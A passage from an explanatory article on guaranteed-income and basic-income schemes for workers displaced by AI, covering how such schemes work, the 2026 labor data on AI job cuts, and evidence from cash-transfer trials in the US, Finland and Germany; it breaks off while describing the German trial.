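# Income floors for workers displaced by AI: the evidence on whether they can be run, paid for and kept

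## What an income floor is and why AI has revived the idea

An income floor is a public guarantee that a person's income will not fall below a set level. A government can provide one by sending everyone the same sum, topping up low earnings, or replacing part of a lost wage. The idea dates back at least to 1797, when Thomas Paine proposed paying every citizen a lump sum at 21, funded by a tax on inheritances. In 1962 the economist Milton Friedman argued for payments through the tax system to people with low earnings. In 1970 the US House of Representatives passed Richard Nixon's plan for a floor under the incomes of families with children, but it failed in the Senate. Interest has returned because AI might take over many jobs faster than workers can find new ones.

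### What each kind of floor pays

Two hypothetical workers show how the main schemes differ. Ana loses a job paying $50,000 a year on 1 January and finds no work for two years. Ben, who has the same job and salary, keeps his. In this example, the government sets the floor at $12,000 a year ($1,000 a month), below the US poverty line of about $16,000 for one person.

| Scheme | Rule in this example | Ana, year 1 | Ana, year 2 | Ben, each year |
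|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income (UBI) | $1,000 a month to every person, with no test of income and no duty to work | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000, before any new tax |
| Guaranteed income | $1,000 a month, to spend freely, for people with incomes under $30,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Negative income tax | $12,000 at zero earnings, less 50 cents for each dollar earned | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
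| Unemployment insurance | Half of past pay, for up to 26 weeks | $12,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Citizens' dividend | An equal share of a public fund's returns, here $1,500 a year | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

Unemployment insurance is the only one of these that most American workers already have. The table shows roughly the usual rule, though each state also caps the weekly amount and some stop paying sooner. In Ana's first year it pays her slightly more than the $12,000 floor would. Then it stops, because its designers assumed that unemployed workers would soon find new jobs.

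A citizens' dividend usually comes from a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns a government can spend on services or pay to citizens. Alaska has paid one out of its oil wealth since 1982. Everyone gets the dividend without having to prove need, but its size depends on markets and politics, not on what Ana needs to live on.

The guaranteed income in the table has a means test, a check of income or savings that decides who gets paid and how much. Ana's $12,000 assumes that officials look at what she earns now. If they use her last tax return, which shows $50,000, her money could come a year late. A limit on savings might also exclude her. If the limit were $10,000, Ana, who has $15,000 saved, would have to spend $5,000 before she qualified.

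The withdrawal rate is the amount of benefit a person loses for each extra dollar earned. In the negative income tax above it is 50%. If Ana finds part-time work that pays $10,000, her payment drops by $5,000 to $7,000, and her total income comes to $17,000. Payroll tax takes another 7.65 cents of each dollar, so she keeps about 42 cents of every dollar she earns. The payment at any level of earnings is

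payment = floor − (withdrawal rate × earnings)

and it runs out where earnings equal the floor divided by the withdrawal rate, here $12,000 ÷ 0.5 = $24,000. A government that wants work to pay better can lower the rate. At 20%, though, the payment runs out only at $60,000, and Ben, with his job intact, would collect $2,000 a year. Every design has to trade the height of the floor against the reward for working and the number of people on the rolls.

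Whether Ben's $12,000 from the UBI is wasted depends on the tax that comes with it. Suppose the government introduces a 24% tax on earnings to help pay for the scheme. Ben receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 in tax, while Ana receives $12,000 and pays nothing. The gross cost, meaning all the money paid out, is $24,000 for the two of them. The net cost subtracts what the same people pay back in tax or lose in benefits that the scheme replaces. Here it is $12,000, which people who earn more than Ben have to cover. Everyone earning up to Ben's level of pay ends up with the same income as under a negative income tax with a 24% withdrawal rate. Much of the disagreement over whether a UBI is affordable arises because some people quote the gross cost and others the net cost. The gross cost still matters politically because it determines how much money has to pass through the tax system.

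Having more money can also change how much people work, even if what they keep from each hour of work stays the same. This is called the income effect. Ben earns about $25 an hour. If an extra $1,000 a month, with no new tax, led him to cut his week from 40 hours to 38, he would earn about $2,500 less over the year. That drop would be an income effect, because he would still get $25 for each hour he worked. Under the negative income tax, Ana has more money but also keeps less of each dollar she earns, so a trial of it measures the combined effect of both.

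If Ana takes a new job at $35,000, her unemployment insurance ends and the negative income tax pays her nothing. Wage insurance is a temporary payment that replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a lower-paid job. If it covered half the difference between her old and new pay, she would get $7,500 a year.

### AI and jobs in late 2026

Mass unemployment has not arrived. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the unemployment rate at 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by postwar standards. But the rate fell that month because people left the labor force, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The labor force shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Employers also shed 6,000 jobs, while analysts had expected a gain of about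 90,000. Economists disagree about what this means. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because he thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one and employers are running out of people to hire.

The most quoted number on AI layoffs comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of November's 75,321 cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In the year to November, they named it for 142,393 cuts, about 21% of the total, up from 54,694 a year earlier. AI's share rose partly because total announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

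This is a weak measure of what AI does to jobs. Nobody checks the reasons companies give. Companies also announce plans that run over years and may never be fully carried out. Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The monthly numbers also vary widely. CME Group (2026) listed 38,579 AI cuts for May, compared with 1,265 in October. It is hard to believe that AI displaced thirty times as many people in one month as in another so close to it. A few large announcements, and the reasons executives chose to give for them, would produce the same pattern.

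Since 2025, New York has required businesses that file notice of a mass layoff to disclose whether AI played a part. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported that no notice cited AI in the year after the change. Either AI caused none of those layoffs or employers are not admitting it. Employers have more incentive to blame AI in a press release, where it can make them look modern to investors, than on a state form, where it brings only questions. California will start requiring a similar notice in July 2027, along with a quarterly public summary, which may give a better count.

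Even at face value, 142,393 cuts come to less than a tenth of 1% of a labor force of roughly 170 million. A US Census Bureau survey also points to small effects so far. It asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, took these figures as good news, but they are about ten months old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

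The clearest signs of trouble are in hiring, which layoff counts don't measure. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and finds no sign of displacement across the whole economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap. The gap has widened since the team first reported it in August 2025. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in work where people mostly use AI to replace human tasks.

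The 19% gap is a difference between groups, and factors other than AI may explain part of it. The gap remains when the team excludes technology firms and controls for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They call the results descriptive and do not claim to have measured a cause.

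Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the same trouble in the government's household survey. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 rose in June 2026, as it does every summer, and then began to ease. It did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees, even counting those who wanted a job but had stopped searching. The two findings can both be true, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes one in a shop is missing from an exposed occupation but is not unemployed. The survey also includes few new graduates in any month, so it could miss a modest effect.

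If the first harm from AI is that beginners don't get hired, the existing safety net is poorly suited to help them. Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job, in proportion to what they used to earn. If Ana had been 22 and never hired, the table would show zero for her in both years.

### Five tests of workability

The heads of two AI companies have disagreed about how fast AI will displace workers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that AI has so far put fewer people out of work than he thought it would. Both companies have nonetheless proposed ways to share the wealth that AI creates, as have Senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump.

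Any such plan, like any existing benefit, has to pass five tests.

1. Reach: does the money get to the people who need it? One measure is take-up, the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it. If 100 people qualify and 70 get the money, take-up is 70%. Rules can also leave out people in plain need, as unemployment insurance leaves out the 22-year-old.
2. Timing: does it arrive before the rent is due?
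3. Adequacy: is the amount right? It has to be enough to live on, without discouraging more work than the public will accept.
4. Funding: can the government pay for it, year after year?
5. Durability: does it survive changes of government? People can plan around a payment, by retraining or by signing a lease, only if they expect it to continue.

A fast transition complicates timing and funding in particular. If a million people lost their jobs to AI over ten years, there would be about 1,900 new claims a week; over one year, there would be about 19,000. A benefit office can process only so many claims a week. Anthropic (2026), which sells AI models and so has a stake in how the public sees their effects, describes the American record in its economic policy framework. Many states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not keep up with claims during the Covid pandemic,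 and these states took months to implement emergency extensions. A standing federal program lengthens benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but its triggers can activate late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass additional extensions.

Schemes that pay everyone avoid the backlog of claims, but a fund that pays dividends needs years to grow. At 5% a year, $1,000 invested today becomes about $1,280 after five years and about $2,400 after eighteen. Anthropic acknowledges that the investment accounts it proposes cannot alone make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

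Funding an income floor gets harder when jobs disappear because the government also loses the tax on those wages. Each year, the federal government collected $7,650 in payroll taxes on Ana's $50,000 wage, counting her employer's half, and roughly $3,800 in income tax, for a total of about $11,500. When she loses her job, the government loses that revenue and starts paying her $12,000 a year through the negative income tax. The budget is about $23,500 a year worse off, or $23.5 billion for a million workers like her.

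Governments could recover some of that lost tax. If Ana's employer kept everything it saved on her as taxable profit, the 21% federal corporate tax would collect about $11,300, nearly as much as the tax lost on her pay. But the savings may go to customers through lower prices, or to an AI supplier that spends heavily on data centers and owes little tax for years. American governments raise much of their revenue from the labor share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. If the labor share fell over twenty years, a legislature could gradually shift taxes from wages toward capital, but if it fell over two or three, the legislature would probably have to borrow, or pay less than it had promised, just when the most people were applying.

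Officials also would not know at first how long people would need help. A temporary shock calls for help that ends when hiring recovers, while a lasting fall in demand for human work calls for permanent payments and permanent taxes to fund them. The unemployment figures could look the same in both cases for the first year or two.

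## American trials: how much less people work when given cash

An income floor high enough to live on may lead some people to work less. American researchers have measured this effect by giving cash to randomly chosen low-income people and comparing them with those who weren't chosen. The results bear directly on the adequacy test.

### The OpenResearch trial

OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, ran the most detailed recent trial. Sam Altman, who expected technology to displace workers, helped fund it, according to *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026). *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports how the cash affected recipients' work, with estimates revised in January 2026.

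Two non-profit organizations paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. A control group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 and lived in big cities, suburbs or rural counties in northern Illinois or north central Texas. Their household incomes in 2019 were at most three times the poverty line and averaged about $29,900, so $1,000 a month equaled about 40% of the average household's income that year. At the start, 58% of participants had a job.

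The organizers advertised "$50 or more" a month and paid everyone $50 for a period before they drew lots for the $1,000. People who lost interest early could drop out before the draw, and the $50 gave the control group a reason to stay. This worked, and 96% of participants answered the final interview. By Corinth and Mayhew's count, 37% of participants drop out of the data in the average American cash trial.

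Employers in both states report each worker's quarterly pay to the agency that runs unemployment insurance, and the team obtained these wage records for people who consented and could be matched. Interviewers from the University of Michigan also asked about jobs, hours and income after about 18 and 30 months of payments, and participants could log how they had spent whole days in a phone app. Wage records miss most freelance and gig work, while people in interviews forget things or slant their answers. For its preferred estimates of pay and employment, the team used wage records where it had them and interviews for people who had not consented. It gave the later data 70% of the weight, partly because effects may take time to build and the first year fell in the pandemic.

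Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,800 a year (5.4%) lower than the control group's. Nearly all of the difference was lost wages. Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job, and they worked 1 to 2 fewer hours a week, from an average of about 30 that counts people without jobs as working zero hours. These are differences between two groups whose incomes were both rising, because pay for low-wage workers climbed quickly in those years.

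Most of the drop in hours came from people who did not hold a main job at all, and the number with second or third jobs barely changed. Few people cut an hour or two from their week, as Ben did in the earlier example when he went from 40 hours to 38. This may be because low-wage employers seldom let staff choose their hours. At the start of the trial, 44% of participants with jobs wanted either more hours or fewer.

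Recipients' partners also worked less. The combined hours of recipients and their partners fell by 2.5 a week, about twice the drop for recipients alone. This result is less certain than the main results because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and it does not pass their correction for testing many outcomes at once.

The gap in work widened through the second and third years, then narrowed toward the end, when recipients searched harder for jobs. After the payments stopped, wage records still showed a gap, but it was smaller and could be due to chance.

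Vivalt and colleagues had reported mostly smaller effects in the first version of the paper, in July 2024:

| Effect of the payments | July 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's yearly income, leaving out the payments | −$1,500 | −$1,800 |
| Share of recipients with a job | −2.0 points | −4.1 points |
| Recipient's weekly hours | −1.3 to −1.4 | −1 to −2 |
| Household income lost per dollar paid | at least 21 cents | 28 cents |
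| Average spell without work | +1.1 months | +0.8 months |

The wage records explain much of the change in the employment figure. Interviews alone give a fall of 2.3 percentage points, close to the 2024 estimate, and records alone give 6.6. The records might exaggerate the fall if recipients had moved into gig work that employers don't report, but the team looked for this and found little sign of it. The interviews might understate the fall, because recipients came to think worse of people who don't work and may have been reluctant to admit they weren't working. The records also cover fewer than two thirds of the participants. The 4.1 figure is a reasonable middle estimate, but the true number could easily be a couple of points higher or lower.

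### What recipients did with the time

One hope is that an income floor lets people hold out for a better job. Recipients' average spell without work did last longer, by 0.8 months, than the control group's 7.8 months. Recipients were also more likely to be looking for a job, but they sent fewer applications, about 4.7 over three months compared with 5.5 in the control group.

The extra time did not lead to better jobs. The researchers asked 35 questions about pay, benefits, security and daily treatment at work, and found no improvement overall. Recipients' hourly wages were 13 cents lower on average, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. This suggests that a monthly payment alone won't steer workers displaced by AI into better jobs, although the participants were low-income people under 41, most of whom had not just lost a good job.

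According to their phone diaries, recipients spent the largest share of the freed time on leisure. They also spent more time on travel other than commuting. Time spent on child care, exercise, job search and self-improvement hardly changed, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out even small increases. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found limited changes in how couples divided work at home.

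Enrollment in college and other formal education after high school did not rise significantly. Recipients in their twenties may have studied a little more, but older recipients, if anything, studied less. Recipients became more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but they did not start measurably more businesses. Those they did start were small, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine in an apartment block.

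### What happens to each dollar

The control group got $50 a month, so the trial measures the effect of an extra $950 a month, or $11,400 a year. The team's preferred estimate is that household income, leaving out the payments, fell by about $3,200 a year. Dividing one by the other gives

$3,200 ÷ $11,400 ≈ 0.28

For each dollar the program paid, the household earned about 28 cents less, so its income rose by 72 cents. To raise a household's income by $1, a program like this one would have to pay out about $1.39.

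The 28-cent estimate is less certain than it looks because it depends on an adjustment. When participants gave a single figure for their whole household's income, their answers implied a fall of $4,300, or 38 cents per dollar. Single-figure questions had also overstated the fall in recipients' own income, compared with wage records and job-by-job questions, so the researchers scaled down the household estimate by the same proportion. That is sensible, but it assumes that people misjudge their household's income in the same way as their own. The loss in recipients' own income, for which the data are better, is 16 cents per dollar.

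The rest of the dollar is hard to trace. Reported spending rose by about 30 cents, savings and debts changed little, and 44 cents is unaccounted for. People probably forgot to report some of their spending. Even the government's main spending survey captures only about 73% of comparable purchases in the national accounts. Adjusting for this still leaves 25 cents unaccounted for.

Whether 28 cents is a high price depends on how one values the time that people gained. Economists often compare programs by the marginal value of public funds, which is

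what recipients would pay for the benefit ÷ what it costs the government on net

A person who gets $1 with no conditions values it at $1, even if she uses some of it to work less, because she has chosen the free time over the pay. The government's cost is the dollar plus any tax it loses because she earns less. Vivalt and colleagues put the lost tax at about 4 cents, so each dollar of government cost is worth about 96 cents to her (1 ÷ 1.04). The lost tax is small because people on these incomes owe little income tax, so the government mainly loses payroll tax. Employer and employee together pay 15.3%, and 15.3% of the 28 cents in lost earnings is about 4 cents.

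A value near one is normal for cash paid to low-income households, and means that recipients value the transfer at almost as much as it costs the public. Long-term effects on children could raise or lower that figure. Whether the transfer is worth making depends on how much more a dollar matters to a poor family than to the taxpayer who supplied it.

The calculation also leaves out the harm done by the tax that pays for the program. Nobody in this trial paid one, but in the earlier UBI example Ben paid a 24% tax on his earnings, and such a tax reduces what people keep from working. The trial therefore probably understates how much work would fall under a UBI funded by a tax on wages.

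### Protecting recipients' other benefits

An extra $1,000 a month may push a poor family over the income limit for food aid or health insurance and leave it little better off. The trial organizers had to negotiate exemptions to prevent this.

Illinois passed a law, SB 1735, so that the payments would not count against food stamps, cash welfare, child care assistance, energy assistance or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Texas protected only Medicaid and energy assistance. For food stamps and cash welfare, Texas officials ignored the first $300 a quarter and counted the other $2,700 as income. Food stamps normally shrink by about 30 cents for each dollar of counted income, so a Texas household could lose up to $270 a month in food stamps. Across both states, benefits fell by only about $200 a year on average, a drop that was not statistically distinguishable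 from zero.

The organizers excluded groups for which they could not get an exemption. These were households that received Supplemental Security Income (a means-tested benefit for disabled and older people), individuals on disability insurance, and most people in subsidized housing. The payments counted as gifts from a charity, so recipients owed no tax on them.

A national floor could not exclude disabled people and public housing tenants, and it would be a government payment rather than a charitable gift. Congress would have to decide, for each existing benefit, whether the floor added to it or replaced it. If the floor replaced too much, some of the poorest households would gain nothing.

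### The negative income tax experiments

Between 1968 and 1982 the US government ran four experiments with a negative income tax. Moffitt (1981), in *The negative income tax*, summarizing them for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, considered them the strongest evidence that such payments discourage work. About 8,700 families took part. The floors ranged from half the poverty line to 135% of it, and withdrawal rates mostly from 30% to 70%. Burtless, in *The Work Response*, compared the yearly hours of families in the plans with those of control families:

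| Experiment | Families | Husbands' hours | Wives' hours | Single mothers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1,357 | −1.2% | −24.6% | none enrolled |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 809 | −2.8% | −27.9% | few enrolled |
| Gary, Indiana | 1,780 | −6.5% | +5.0% | −30.0% |
| Seattle and Denver | 4,800 | −8.8% | −17.9% | −14.0% |
| Weighted average | | −7% | −17% | −17% |

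The percentage drops in wives' hours are large partly because many wives worked few hours to begin with. In New Jersey, the 24.6% drop was only 56 hours a year, about an hour a week. As in the OpenResearch trial, people worked less mostly by spending longer out of work, and the weekly hours of those who kept their jobs changed little.

Half a century after the experiments, Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, reanalyzed the data on two-parent families. In Gary and Seattle, families in the plans already differed from control families before payments began, which suggests that random assignment failed. In Denver, New Jersey and a similar Canadian experiment in Manitoba, they found larger reductions in work than the accepted estimates. Men worked 6% to 10% less. Women's work fell by 17% to 36%, depending on the place and on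 whether the measure was having a job or hours worked. Earlier analysts of the New Jersey data had excluded about half of the families, which modern methods make unnecessary.

### Compton, Chelsea and the small pilots

In Compton, a low-income city in Los Angeles County, a charity program paid 695 households about $500 a month for two years from early 2021, while a control group of 1,402 households got no payments. *The Design and Impact of Cash Transfers* (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that after 18 months, recipient households' income, excluding the payments, was $333 a month (10%) lower than the control group's. The recipient households analyzed got about $450 a month on average, so lost income offset roughly three quarters of the payments.

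Average weekly hours did not change. The share of recipients in work was 5 percentage points lower, which could be due to chance. People who had worked fewer than 20 hours a week at the start were 13 percentage points less likely to be working. An earlier version of the paper, *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income*, reported no effect on full-time workers. Single mothers seemed to work about six more hours a week.

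These results are hard to reconcile. A household's income can fall by a tenth with no change in hours if its members move to worse-paid jobs, but Balakrishnan and colleagues also found that recipients spent less than the control group, which is odd for people who had just been given money. Paying off debt might explain some of it. Only 51% of households answered the survey, including 374 that received the cash, and in a sample of that size a few unusual households can change the average a lot. The Compton result is consistent with the OpenResearch finding on employment but adds little confidence about the size of the effect.

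Starting in November 2020, Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid 1,067 people $400 a month for nine months, with 730 others as the control group. According to Vivalt and colleagues, researchers found no significant effect on employment or hours.

Dozens of smaller pilots followed. Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, gathered the 30 that chose recipients by lottery and published results on employment. On average, the share of recipients with a job rose by 0.8 percentage points. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients (Compton, Chelsea, OpenResearch and a Los Angeles program), it fell by 3.2 points.

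The larger trials deserve more weight. Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer. In a trial with 151 recipients, a slightly larger control group and about half of the people in work, chance alone can move the employment gap between the groups by about 11 percentage points in either direction, even if nobody drops out. A trial that small would usually miss a 4-point fall in employment and could easily show a rise. Large trials can have problems too. The Los Angeles trial, the largest, with 3,202 recipients, lost 55% of its participants.

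Advocates read the pilots differently. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviewed more than 40 of them and concluded that cash strengthens employment and that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programs. The organization campaigns for guaranteed income and has funded pilots. The review includes studies that did not assign the cash at random, as well as participants' own accounts.

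The OpenResearch data show how misleading a study without a control group could be in those years. Among recipients of $1,000 a month, 58% had a job at the start and about 72% reported having one during the payments. In the control group, the share rose from 59% to 74%. Most of the recipients who found work would have done so anyway as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Even among careful trials, a count of positive results is weak evidence, because roughly half of the pilots would show a rise by chance if cash had no effect.

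### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the size of the payment is taken into account. If people in Chelsea had responded to each dollar as people did in the OpenResearch trial in Illinois and Texas, receiving $400 a month instead of $950 would have reduced employment by about 1.7 points. A trial of Chelsea's size has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so its finding of no significant effect is compatible with both no response and the same response per dollar as in Illinois and Texas.

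The effect on work also depends on how quickly payments shrink as earnings rise. The recent trials let people keep the full payment whatever they earned, so they measure only the effect of having more income. The older experiments reduced payments as earnings rose, which also lowered the gain from working. In Seattle and Denver, two-parent families received about $2,700 a year more than control families got from existing welfare programs, in 1985 dollars, and earned almost $1,800 less. Lost earnings offset about 67 cents of each extra dollar they received, compared with 28 cents in the OpenResearch trial. Burtless pointed out that the government had spent nearly $3 to raise these families' incomes by $1.

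At a withdrawal rate of about 50%, the $1,800 drop in earnings added $900 to these families' payments, which would otherwise have been $1,800. If they valued the plan at roughly $1,800, its marginal value of public funds was about 67 cents for each dollar of the $2,700 cost, well below the 96 cents for unconditional cash. A negative income tax keeps the gross cost down, as Ben's case showed, but it discourages work most among the people it is meant to help.

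A withdrawal rate also gives people larger payments if they under-report their earnings, and this distorted the older experiments. When researchers later checked reports from Gary against employers' wage records, the fall in earnings disappeared. In Seattle and Denver, the fall in wives' earnings nearly disappeared, while the falls for husbands and single mothers mostly remained. In the OpenResearch trial, where under-reporting did not increase payments, the wage records showed a larger fall in work than the interviews did. A government that withdraws its floor as earnings rise would need quick and reliable information about pay, because an hour of hidden work costs taxpayers as much as an hour not worked.

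Finally, people cut their work more when they expect the payments to last. Some families in Seattle and Denver joined for five years and others for three. Husbands on the five-year plan cut their hours by up to 13%, about twice the reduction on the three-year plan. Single mothers on the five-year plan cut theirs by up to 32%, and took about four and a half years to make 90% of the full adjustment. Recipients of the OpenResearch payments knew the money would stop after three years. A worker who quits with two years of payments left still has to worry about finding a job afterwards, and a permanent floor would remove some of that worry.

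Short trials can also overstate how much less people would work under a permanent program. When the withdrawal rate is high, a temporary program lets people take time off for a few years with little loss of income, and they may do so while they can. Burtless thought the experiments had probably understated the long-run response to a generous floor with a withdrawal rate of 50% or less, but he was less sure about smaller floors with higher rates.

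### Modest, or a loss with nothing to show for it?

OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* (2024) gave its results a favorable reading, describing a "modest reduction in employment" among people who stayed engaged in work. The numbers largely support this. The payments were worth about 40% of the average household's income before the trial, but recipients cut their hours by only about 4%, or about 15 minutes per working day. The trial does not support the fear that most people would quit if the state paid them $1,000 a month. Economists who forecast the results expected a fall in work of roughly this size, or perhaps slightly smaller.

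But OpenResearch wrote that summary when the estimated fall in employment was half what it is now. The revised paper calls the effect "moderate", which seems fairer. Counting partners' reduced hours roughly doubles the amount of work lost per payment. The effect also grew over time, and evidence from Seattle and Denver suggests that a permanent payment would have a larger one. These findings don't rule out an income floor, but a government that budgeted on the July 2024 figures would probably underestimate its cost.

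Critics stress that recipients worked less without gaining much in training, better jobs or new businesses. The evidence on job quality is strong because the estimates are precise enough to rule out even small gains. The results also contradict what many economists expected. The same forecasters predicted that wages would rise and that enrollment in education would increase by 2 to 3 points, but the measured change in enrollment in the final year was 0.4 points.

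The evidence on education and business is weaker. A rise of up to 2.5 points in business activity is consistent with the data, and the effect was growing in the third year. Recipients in their twenties cut their work the most, but they may also have studied more, and a degree takes time to raise pay. This offers some hope for young people whom AI shuts out of entry-level jobs, but the education gains are too uncertain for a government to count on.

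Recipients evidently valued their extra free time, since they gave up pay for it, but the critics' reading also treats that time as worthless. A taxpayer may still object to funding someone else's leisure, and the marginal value of public funds cannot settle that argument because it counts only what recipients gain. The time off did not lastingly improve recipients' reported wellbeing, which rose in the first year and then fell back to the control group's level.

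Both readings assume that there are jobs to go back to. Employers were short of staff during the trial, particularly in Texas, where employment grew faster than in Illinois and recipients cut their work by more. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that people may leave a job more readily when they expect to find another soon, though the states also differ in other ways, including living costs and how generous their benefits are. If AI made jobs scarce, fewer people might dare to quit. Anyone who did quit would also leave a vacancy for someone who wanted it, so each job given up would cost the economy less than in 2022. The recent trials give little evidence on either possibility. Most began after unemployment had fallen back close to its pre-pandemic low. A few were already running when unemployment jumped to 14.8% in April 2020, but the pandemic had closed workplaces and the federal government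 was sending out large sums of its own.

The OpenResearch team asked participants for permission to follow their administrative records for 30 years, and nearly nine in ten agreed. Those records should eventually show whether the people who spent longer out of work earned less for years after the payments stopped, and whether the younger ones who studied earned more.

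## Trials with unemployed people, middle earners and whole villages

The American trials mostly gave extra money to people on low incomes while employers were hiring. Workers displaced by AI would have just lost a job, some would be used to a middle income, and many of their neighbors might be out of work too. Trials in Finland, Germany and Kenya each match part of that situation.

### Finland: people without jobs

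In 2017 and 2018 the Finnish government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, tax-free, with no duty to look for work. Kela, the agency that runs Finnish social security, chose them at random from about 175,000 people aged 25 to 58 who were on the minimum unemployment benefit. The rest served as the control group. A special law made participation compulsory, so recipients did not select themselves, and official registers recorded employment in both groups.

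The €560 was roughly what these people already received after tax. Recipients who stayed unemployed were freed from the rules but got almost no extra money, while those who found a job kept the payment on top of their wages. The trial therefore tested something different from the OpenResearch trial, which gave people more money whether or not they worked.

Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculated how much the payment increased the gain from working. An ordinary Finnish claimant loses 50 cents of unemployment benefit for each euro earned above €300 a month, pays tax, and often loses housing benefit. On a job paying €2,000 a month, these losses took 65.5% of the control group's pay on average, leaving them €690 a month better off than if they had not taken the job. Recipients lost 42.5% and were about €1,150 a month better off.

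The effect on employment was small:

| Finnish trial | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Days worked, control group | 49 | 77 |
| Extra days worked by recipients | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Range consistent with the data | −2.3 to 5.4 | 1.3 to 11.9 |
| Extra earnings over the year | €9 | €295 |

Chance could easily explain the first-year difference. The second-year gain in days is statistically significant, but the government changed the unemployment rules on 1 January 2018. Under the new "activation model", claimants lost 4.65% of their benefit for three months unless they had worked at least 18 hours, or spent five days in an employment program, during the previous three months. The control group could lose that share of their whole benefit, while recipients could lose it only from any top-up they claimed beyond the €560.

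If the threat pushed the control group into work, it narrowed the gap between the groups, and the payment's own effect was larger than 6.6 days. But the reform also set off a public argument about getting claimants into work, which may have alerted recipients to how much they stood to gain from a job. In that case the payment's own effect was smaller than 6.6 days. Verho and colleagues therefore attribute the second-year result to the payment and the reform together. The official headline figure has the same problem. *Results of the basic income experiment* (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, 2020) reported a gain of six days for the year from November 2017, and the new rules applied for ten of those twelve months.

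Even a gain of 12 days would be a weak response to such a large increase in the reward for work. The participants' circumstances probably explain much of the weak response. About a third had only a basic education, a quarter had a native language other than Finland's official ones, and 16% had a medical condition that made work harder to find. Kari Hämäläinen, who led the employment study, concluded that neither bureaucracy nor money was what kept some claimants from finding work. People who lost skilled jobs to AI might respond more strongly, provided that employers were hiring.

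Recipients did not have to use the employment services, but in 2017 they spent only 11% fewer days in employment programs than the control group. Claimants get small supplements for attending these programs, and parents had to keep following the ordinary rules to get the child supplement to their benefit. The trial was therefore a less complete test of unconditional payments than its rules suggest.

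### Trust and wellbeing in Finland

In phone interviews toward the end of the trial, recipients reported being more satisfied with their lives and having less mental strain and loneliness than the control group. About 22% of recipients described themselves as depressed, compared with 32% of the control group, according to IFLScience. Recipients also trusted other people and public institutions more, and felt more confident about their future.

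These differences may partly reflect who answered the survey, since only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group did. People with a foreign native language made up a quarter of those in the trial but only 13% of the recipients and 10% of the controls who answered. *Evaluation of the experiment*, by Jauhiainen, Kangas and colleagues, gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. That corrects for age or language, but not for the possibility that contented recipients were more willing to respond. The University of Bath's *All you need is trust! Results from the Finnish basic income experiment* (2019) called the survey results "indicative rather than confirmatory".

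Official records don't depend on who answers a phone survey, and they show smaller effects in the same direction. In *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues report that recipients may have bought 8% to 11% fewer psychiatric drugs. They also cite evidence that recipients were more likely to vote, which fits the survey's finding on trust. Other effects were small, and after the payments stopped, recipients' lives largely returned to the same course as the control group's.

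The trial cannot show how much of the gains came from freedom from conditions and how much from extra money. Although the payment replaced an existing benefit, recipients ended up with about €1,360 more on average in the first year, because nearly all of them got an overlapping benefit payment in January 2017 and those who found work kept the €560.

### Germany: people with jobs and modest pay

The German trial paid €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years from June 2021. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen, which supports basic income, funded it from private donations. More than two million people applied. The researchers selected applicants aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. They sorted these candidates into groups of 32 similar people and drew lots within each group. The analysis covers 107 recipients and 1,580 people in the control group.

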